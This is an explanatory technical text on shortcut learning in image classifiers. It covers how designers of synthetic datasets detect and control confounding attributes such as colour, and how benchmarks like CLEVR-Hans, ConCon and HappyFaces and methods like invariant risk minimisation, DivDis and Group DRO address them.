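The next step is to compute the attribute-only baseline for each recorded attribute, which shows whether a network could score well using that attribute alone. Two attributes can still predict the answer together when neither does alone, as number and colour did under the exclusive-or rule. Size and colour could reveal the number of discs in the same way. A designer can detect this by fitting a simple classifier to all the attributes except the intended concept and comparing its accuracy with chance.

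The baselines should come from the images the designer will use, because a small random sample can easily contain correlations introduced by sampling. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* distinguishes these from correlations that exist in the world. If a program picks one of four colours at random for each of 60 disc images, the best rule based on colour will on average fit nearly 40% of them rather than 25%. With 6,000 images, the figure is about 26%.

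This kind of calculation doesn't cover attributes that the designer didn't record, such as a rendering error that affects only one class. Shuffling the pixels within each image is a partial check because it destroys the discs but keeps the colours and the total coloured area. A classifier that still predicts the number of discs above chance must be using the colours or the area.

### Randomising, balancing or removing colour

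Randomising colour makes it independent of number on average. Balancing includes the same number of images for each combination of attributes, so the baseline for colour is exactly 25% in a sample of any size. But the number of combinations grows quickly, and six attributes with four values each give 4,096. A designer can balance the attributes that networks are most likely to use and randomise the rest. Neither method can make number independent of total area, item size and spacing at once, so counting tests need further controls.

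Removing colour altogether seems simpler, but it can leave a trace. The standard conversion to greyscale computes a weighted sum of the red, green and blue values of each pixel:

grey = 0.299 × red + 0.587 × green + 0.114 × blue

Each value runs from 0 to 255, and the weights reflect how bright each colour looks to people. The four disc colours become four different shades:

| Colour | Red, green and blue values | Grey level |
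|---|---|---|
| Blue | 0, 0, 255 | 29 |
| Red | 255, 0, 0 | 76 |
| Green | 0, 255, 0 | 150 |
| Yellow | 255, 255, 0 | 226 |

If each number of discs has its own colour, a weighted greyscale conversion gives each number its own shade of grey, and a network can still get every answer right without counting. Averaging the red, green and blue values instead gives the same shade, 85, for pure red, green and blue, but 170 for yellow.

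The simplest solution is to draw every disc in the same grey from the start. If the designer has to convert existing images, the original colours must all become the same grey level. For example, pure red and a darker green (RGB 0, 130, 0) both become 76. The designer can check whether any trace of colour remains by training a classifier to recover the original colour from converted images that all show the same number of discs. The greyscale networks that Arjovsky and colleagues trained on Coloured MNIST apparently had no trace of colour to use. They scored about 73% in both training and test, whereas a trace would have raised the training score and lowered the test score.

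Even complete removal deals with only one attribute. When Scimeca and colleagues removed colour as a predictor, their networks relied on size instead.

### Random colours in training or only in the test

Random colours have different effects in training and in testing. When colours are random in training, the network learns to ignore them because using them doesn't reduce the error. A good score then shows that the network can learn number when colour is useless, but not which attribute it would use if colour and number both predicted the label.

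To find out whether a network relies on colour or number, the designer keeps the two linked in training and randomises colour only in the test. A network that relies on colour then scores 25% on the disc images, because a quarter of them still have the colour that matches their number, while one that relies on number scores 100%. The contrast is clearer on the mismatched images alone, where the two networks score 0% and 100%.

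*Predicting is not Understanding* (Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, 2022) used this method with four competing attributes. Each image was a collage of four tiles, showing a handwritten digit, a vehicle, an item of clothing and a house number. In training, all four tiles predicted the label perfectly. In each of the four test sets, only one tile still predicted the label, and the others were randomised. An ordinary network scored about 99% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, the same as guessing, on the other three sets, so it had learned to use only the digit.

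A network that fails a test like this may still be able to learn the other attributes. To check, the designer needs to train a second network of the same kind with random colours. This training teaches the network to ignore only the colours in the training set, so a network trained with red, green, blue and yellow discs may still make mistakes on purple ones.

### Held-out combinations and matched pairs

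Holding out combinations prevents a network from succeeding by memorising how each combination looks, but it can also create a new confounding link. Suppose the designer balances the disc images but leaves out a different colour for each number, so the network never sees three yellow discs in training. Each colour now occurs with only three numbers, and the baseline for colour rises from 25% to 33%. The network may learn that yellow rules out three, which is wrong for every held-out image of three yellow discs. As with partial exposure, an error on these images may come from that link rather than from an inability to combine a familiar number with a familiar colour. With ten numbers and ten colours, the same design raises the baseline only from 10% to 11%.

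Held-out combinations also lose their value as a test if the designer uses them to choose the network's settings, because the choice then depends on the test answers. The designer can use one set of held-out combinations to choose the settings and another to calculate the final score.

Matched pairs isolate the effect of one attribute on a single answer. The usual score is the share of pairs for which the answer changes, and lower is better. A network that answers "three" to every image therefore gets a perfect score of zero. Pairs that differ in number but not in colour can identify such a network, because its answer stays the same when it should change.

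Networks can also give different answers after trivial edits to an image. If moving the discs by one pixel changes 4% of answers and repainting them changes 5%, colour itself has little effect. Repainting may also affect how visible the discs are. Yellow has a grey level of 226 and white 255, so a network may miss yellow discs on a white background even if it doesn't associate yellow with any number.

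### Accuracy by combination and by random seed

An average over all test images can hide complete failure on those where the confounding attribute doesn't match the correct answer. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, demonstrated this with a synthetic dataset, Squares. The network has to classify a small red square as dark or bright. Background brightness matched the correct answer in 98% of the images, which left only eight training images for each mismatched combination.

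| Images | All images | Average of the four combinations | Worst combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Validation, with the same link | 97.5% | 49.7% | 0% |
| Test, all combinations equally common | 51.1% | 51.1% | 1.8% |

The network scored 97.5% overall on the validation images, which researchers use to choose between versions of a network, even though it was following the background. Breaking down its accuracy on the training images would not have revealed this either, because it had memorised the few mismatched ones, so the breakdown has to use new images.

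A test set also needs enough images of each combination. The validation set had only two images of each mismatched combination, so accuracy on either could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A designer of synthetic images can generate hundreds for each combination, but the lowest score will still be partly due to chance. If a network's true accuracy is 90% on all 16 combinations and each has 100 test images, the lowest measured accuracy will typically be about 85%.

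Because results can also depend on the random seed, the designer should report the score from each run as well as the average. If half the networks learn number and half learn colour, their average accuracy on mismatched images is 50%, although no single network scores near 50%. An experiment with only a few runs may also miss a less common outcome. If one network in five learns a different rule, there is a 33% chance that none of the networks in five runs will learn it, and it takes 14 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

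### Colour and material in CLEVR-Hans

Two benchmarks apply several of these controls to scenes with more than one object. Both use CLEVR, a program that renders three-dimensional scenes of cubes, spheres and cylinders in different sizes, colours and materials. CLEVR-Hans, which Wolfgang Stammer and others released in 2021, takes its name from Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand questions but was responding to the questioner's face. The version with three classes has these rules:

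| Class | Labelling rule | Confounding attribute in training and validation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A large cube and a large cylinder | The large cube is always grey |
| 2 | A small metal cube and a small sphere | The small sphere is always metal |
| 3 | A large blue sphere and a small yellow sphere | None |

In the test images, the large cube of class 1 can have any colour and the small sphere of class 2 can be made of either material. A convolutional network scored almost 100% on the validation images and about 70% on the test images. The accuracy of a neuro-symbolic model, which lists each object's attributes and classifies the image from that list, fell from about 99% to 82%.

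Class 3 has no confounding attribute, so it serves as a comparison within the same test. If the classes were equally common and the convolutional network made no errors on class 3, it must have classified only about 55% of the images in the other two classes correctly. As in other cue-conflict tests, the training images did not rule out the shortcut, since the rule "a large grey cube and a large cylinder" fits every training image of class 1.

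### Confounding attributes that change over time in ConCon

Busch, Kamath and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the Truth?*, built the ConCon dataset to study confounding attributes that change from one batch of data to the next. Every image has four objects, and the labelling rule is always that a positive image contains a sphere and a small cube. The training images come in three batches, called tasks. In the first, every positive image also contains a blue object and no negative image does. The confounder is a metal object in the second batch and a large object in the third.

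The dataset has two versions. In the "strict" version, blue objects can appear in both positive and negative images of the second and third batches, so blue doesn't predict the label there. In the "disjoint" version, blue objects appear only in the first batch, metal objects only in the second and large objects only in the third.

This difference determines which rules fit all three batches. In the disjoint version, the rule "anything blue, metal or large" fits every image, although it doesn't mention spheres or cubes. In the strict version it fails, because many negative images in the first batch contain metal or large objects. Any rule *r* that fits every possible strict image must satisfy

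*g* and (*b* or *m* or *l*) ⇒ *r* ⇒ *g* or (*b* and *m* and *l*)

where *g* is the intended rule and *b*, *m* and *l* mean that the image contains a blue, metal or large object. The rule *r* can therefore differ from the intended one only on positive images with none of the three attributes and on negative images with all of them.

The disjoint version also fails to test part of the labelling rule. Its negative images contain no large objects, so none shows a sphere with a large cube. As a result, the rule "a sphere and any cube" also fits all the training images.

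Busch and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 and a neuro-symbolic model in three ways: on all batches together, on one batch after another, and on a growing collection that kept earlier batches. The table shows accuracy on test images without the confounding links, where guessing scores 50%. Models trained on similar images without those links scored 97.0% and 80.3%.

| Training | ResNet-18, strict | Neuro-symbolic, strict | ResNet-18, disjoint | Neuro-symbolic, disjoint |
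|---|---|---|---|---|
| All batches together | 95.7% | 70.8% | 50.0% | 50.7% |
| Growing collection | 72.6% | 69.9% | 49.9% | 50.8% |
| One batch after another | 50.0% | 49.8% | 48.1% | 50.0% |

In the strict version, each batch on its own had a perfect shortcut, but the ResNet learned the intended rule almost perfectly when it trained on all the batches together. When it trained on them one after another, it relied on the shortcut in the latest batch and classified images from earlier batches at chance.

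The growing collection ended with the same images as joint training, but the ResNet scored 23 points lower. It had learned to rely on blue objects before the later batches were added, and the new images didn't fully undo this. The neuro-symbolic model lost only about one point, so the order of training doesn't harm every network equally. A designer who finds a confounding attribute after training should therefore consider retraining from scratch on the corrected images as well as continuing to train the existing network.

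Storing old examples doesn't help when the combined data still allow a shortcut. On the disjoint images, several methods that stored them kept accuracy near 100% on all three batches but scored about 50% on the unconfounded test.

### Training methods for data that cannot be balanced

Researchers can't always generate the missing combinations, particularly with photographs. Some training methods are designed to find the intended rule without them, but each needs information that ordinary training doesn't use.

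| Method | How it works | Extra information |
|---|---|---|
| Invariant risk minimisation | Looks for a rule that is equally suitable for several training sets | Separate training sets in which the confounding link differs in strength |
| Diversify and Disambiguate | Learns several rules and then chooses one | Unlabelled images that break the link, and something to choose by, such as a few labels |
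| Last-layer retraining | Refits the class readout on balanced images | Some images of every combination, with the confounding attribute recorded |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) | Gives more weight to the combinations with the highest error | The same, with the attribute recorded for all training and validation images |
| Concept-vector correction | Removes or penalises the direction that represents the confounding attribute | The attribute recorded for enough images of one class to fit the vector |
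| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | Edits images until the network changes its answer, and adds the misleading ones to the training set | A teacher who can label the edited images correctly |

The program that generates synthetic images records every attribute. But a designer who can generate the missing combinations of attributes can usually label them and train on them directly, so synthetic datasets are mainly useful for testing these methods before applying them to photographs.

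### Invariant risk minimisation

In ConCon, pooling the batches weakened each shortcut, because blue predicted the label in only one of them. Pooling doesn't solve the problem in Coloured MNIST, where colour predicts the noisy label better than shape does in both training sets. Arjovsky and colleagues instead kept the two sets separate and looked for a predictor Φ that neither set gave any reason to adjust. The practical version of their method minimises

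Σ_e [ *R*_e(Φ) + λ · (d*R*_e(*w*Φ)/d*w* at *w* = 1)² ]

where *R*_e is the average error on training set *e*. The number *w* multiplies all the predictor's outputs, which makes its answers more or less confident. If changing *w* slightly would reduce the error on one set, the derivative isn't zero and the predictor pays a penalty, whose size depends on λ.

Colour matches the label in 80% of one training set and 90% of the other. A predictor that uses only colour should therefore give odds of 4 to 1 on the first set and 9 to 1 on the second, so no single level of confidence is right for both. Shape matches the label in 75% of both sets, so a predictor that uses only shape should give odds of 3 to 1 on each, and its penalty is zero.

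With this objective, a network scored 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test. Ordinary training gave 87.4% and 17.1%, and the most a network could score from shape alone is 75%. The method therefore removed most of the reliance on colour. It can't work when colour matches the label perfectly in every training set, because predicting from colour then works equally well in all of them.

Kamath and colleagues later showed that a predictor can use colour and still avoid the penalty, because the practical version depends only on whether the outputs need rescaling. Their simplified dataset has 10% label noise, and colour disagrees with the label in 20% of one training set and 25% of the other. A predictor that follows shape with a strength of 0.96 when colour agrees with it and 0.29 when it doesn't has a penalty of exactly zero on both sets. The table compares its squared error with that of two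 other predictors.

| Predictor | Error in training | Error with colours reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Ordinary training | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| Shape and colour, with no penalty | 0.16 | 0.34 |

The last predictor scores better on the objective than shape alone, because it has a lower training error and neither has a penalty. It does worse than ordinary training when the colours reverse. The same calculation gives no such predictor for the percentages in the original Coloured MNIST, so success on that dataset doesn't guarantee success on similar ones.

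Delzer and Bender note in their review that, in independent benchmarks, ordinary training has sometimes matched or outperformed methods for making networks robust.

### Diversify and Disambiguate

When colour always matches number, the training data do not show which attribute the label refers to. Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) address this in *Diversify and Disambiguate* with DivDis, a two-stage method that trains one network to learn several rules at once.

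1. The network has several output layers, called heads, which share the earlier layers. All the heads learn to label the training images correctly. On a separate set of unlabelled images, training pushes their answers to be statistically independent of one another.
2. The researchers choose one head. They can label the images on which the heads disagree most and keep the head that gets most of them right. They can also inspect which part of an image each head uses.

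For heads with answers *ŷ*₁, *ŷ*₂ and so on, the first stage minimises

Σ_i error(*ŷ*_i) + λ₁ Σ_{i≠j} *I*(*ŷ*_i; *ŷ*_j) + λ₂ Σ_i *D*(*ŷ*_i)

The first term is the error on the labelled images. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers on the unlabelled images. The third measures how far a head's mix of answers on the unlabelled images is from the expected mix, which discourages the head from giving nearly all of them the same answer. Lee and colleagues use independence rather than simple disagreement because two heads that always gave opposite answers on the unlabelled images would disagree completely while using the same attribute.

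In the disc images, one head could learn number and another could learn colour. Both would label the training images correctly but would label an image of three yellow discs differently, and one label for such an image would show which head is correct.

Lee and colleagues tested the method on Waterbirds after removing every training image in which the bird and background didn't match. With two heads and 16 labelled images for choosing between them, accuracy on the worst group was 82.4%. Choosing between two separate networks trained in the ordinary way gave 36.0%. Both of those networks had learned the background, so choosing between them helped little, and the method's gain came from learning different rules.

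The unlabelled images have to include the missing combinations in suitable proportions. Let *m* be the share of unlabelled images on which two intended rules disagree, and suppose each rule gives its two answers equally often. The mutual information between them is then

1 + *m* log₂ *m* + (1 − *m*) log₂ (1 − *m*)

This is zero when *m* is 50%, so the second term rewards the two intended rules. At 10% or 90% it is 0.53 bits, and the term pushes the heads away from that pair towards rules that are closer to independent. *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* (2023) found this dependence in experiments. On simple artificial data, DivDis recovered both the shortcut and the true rule when the unlabelled data were balanced, but missed the true rule when the correlation in those data was reversed.

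DivDis is also less clearly useful when the training set already includes some mismatched images. On CelebA, when both methods' settings were chosen by worst-group accuracy, DivDis scored 55.0% on that measure, compared with 81.1% for a method that trains a second time with more weight on the images the first network got wrong. When settings were chosen by average accuracy alone, the other method's worst-group accuracy fell to 40.6%, while DivDis stayed at 55.0%.

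### Smiling faces with written labels

HappyFaces, a 2022 benchmark, measures how many mismatched images such methods need. Each image shows a face with a word written across it. In the labelled images, every smiling face has the word "HAPPY" and every other face has "SAD", so the label could refer to the expression or the word. The unlabelled images include all four combinations. The mix rate, *m* in the formula above, is the share of unlabelled images in which face and word conflict.

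A method has to produce two classifiers, one for the expression and one for the word. The validation images contain the four combinations of expression and word equally often, and the score is the average accuracy of the two classifiers.

The baseline is 0.75 because a method can reach that score without separating the two attributes. Suppose both classifiers detect only the word. The word classifier is right on every image, and the expression classifier is right only on the half where face and word agree, so the average is (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75. Any two classifiers that give the same answer on every image and are right on the matching images also score 0.75, because their shared answer on each conflicting image is correct for one attribute and wrong for the other. Classifiers that are right on the matching images and guess on the conflicting ones also score 0.75 on average.

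The benchmark therefore reports the lowest mix rate at which both classifiers score above 0.9. A classifier that makes no errors on the matching images must be right on more than 80% of the conflicting ones to reach that score. The benchmark also reports the average score for mix rates from 0% to 30%. The best result at release was 0.925 at a mix rate of 10%, from a then-unpublished method. DivDis worked best at a mix rate of about 50%, as the formula predicts.

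The face and the word occupy different parts of each image, so someone who knew this could crop the images and train each classifier on one part. That would defeat the purpose of the benchmark, although using such knowledge is sensible in a real application.

### A comparison from 2026

Delzer and Bender compared five correction methods on small datasets with strong confounding links, including Squares and Camelyon17, a collection of microscope images of tissue. The task in Camelyon17 is to detect cancer, and the confounding attribute is a colour cast that differs between two hospitals. In the version shown in the table, the colour cast is linked to the cancer images but not to the healthy ones. The table gives accuracy averaged over the four combinations of class and confounding attribute, and then accuracy on the worst combination.

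| Method | Squares | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.1% / 1.8% | 75.4% / 42.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 52.1% / 4.8% | 81.8% / 60.5% |
| Group DRO | 61.3% / 50.3% | 81.0% / 75.6% |
| Removing a concept vector | 78.6% / 37.3% | 81.5% / 65.3% |
| Penalising sensitivity to a concept vector | 79.6% / 53.6% | 75.1% / 54.9% |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 94.5% / 88.3% | 75.4% / 36.2% |

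Counterfactual knowledge distillation had the best average accuracy on six of the nine datasets, but didn't improve it on this version of Camelyon17. Bender, one of the two researchers, also helped develop the method. The researchers used a network trained on balanced data in place of a human teacher, but a user of the method wouldn't have such data. The scores therefore depend on having a teacher who already knows the intended rule and applies it accurately.

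Last-layer retraining did worse on Squares than earlier work suggests, probably because it reused training images. To give every method the same data, Delzer and Bender refitted the last layer on 32 of the original training images. The network had already memorised these, so there was almost no error left to correct. Delzer and Bender note that new images would probably have helped.

Another control groups images by which pixels or features influenced the network, so it needs no records of the confounding attribute. This worked reliably only for Squares. In one version of Camelyon17, the groups reflected a black bar that appeared in a few images rather than the colour cast.

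The ranking of the methods is uncertain. Delzer and Bender chose the settings for most of them using validation sets with as few as two images per mismatched combination. On Squares, Group DRO scored higher with the slightly inaccurate groups from the automatic procedure (64.2%) than with the correct ones (61.3%), and they attribute this to the unreliability of choosing settings from so few images. They also corrected only one trained network per dataset, so some differences between methods could change with another random seed.
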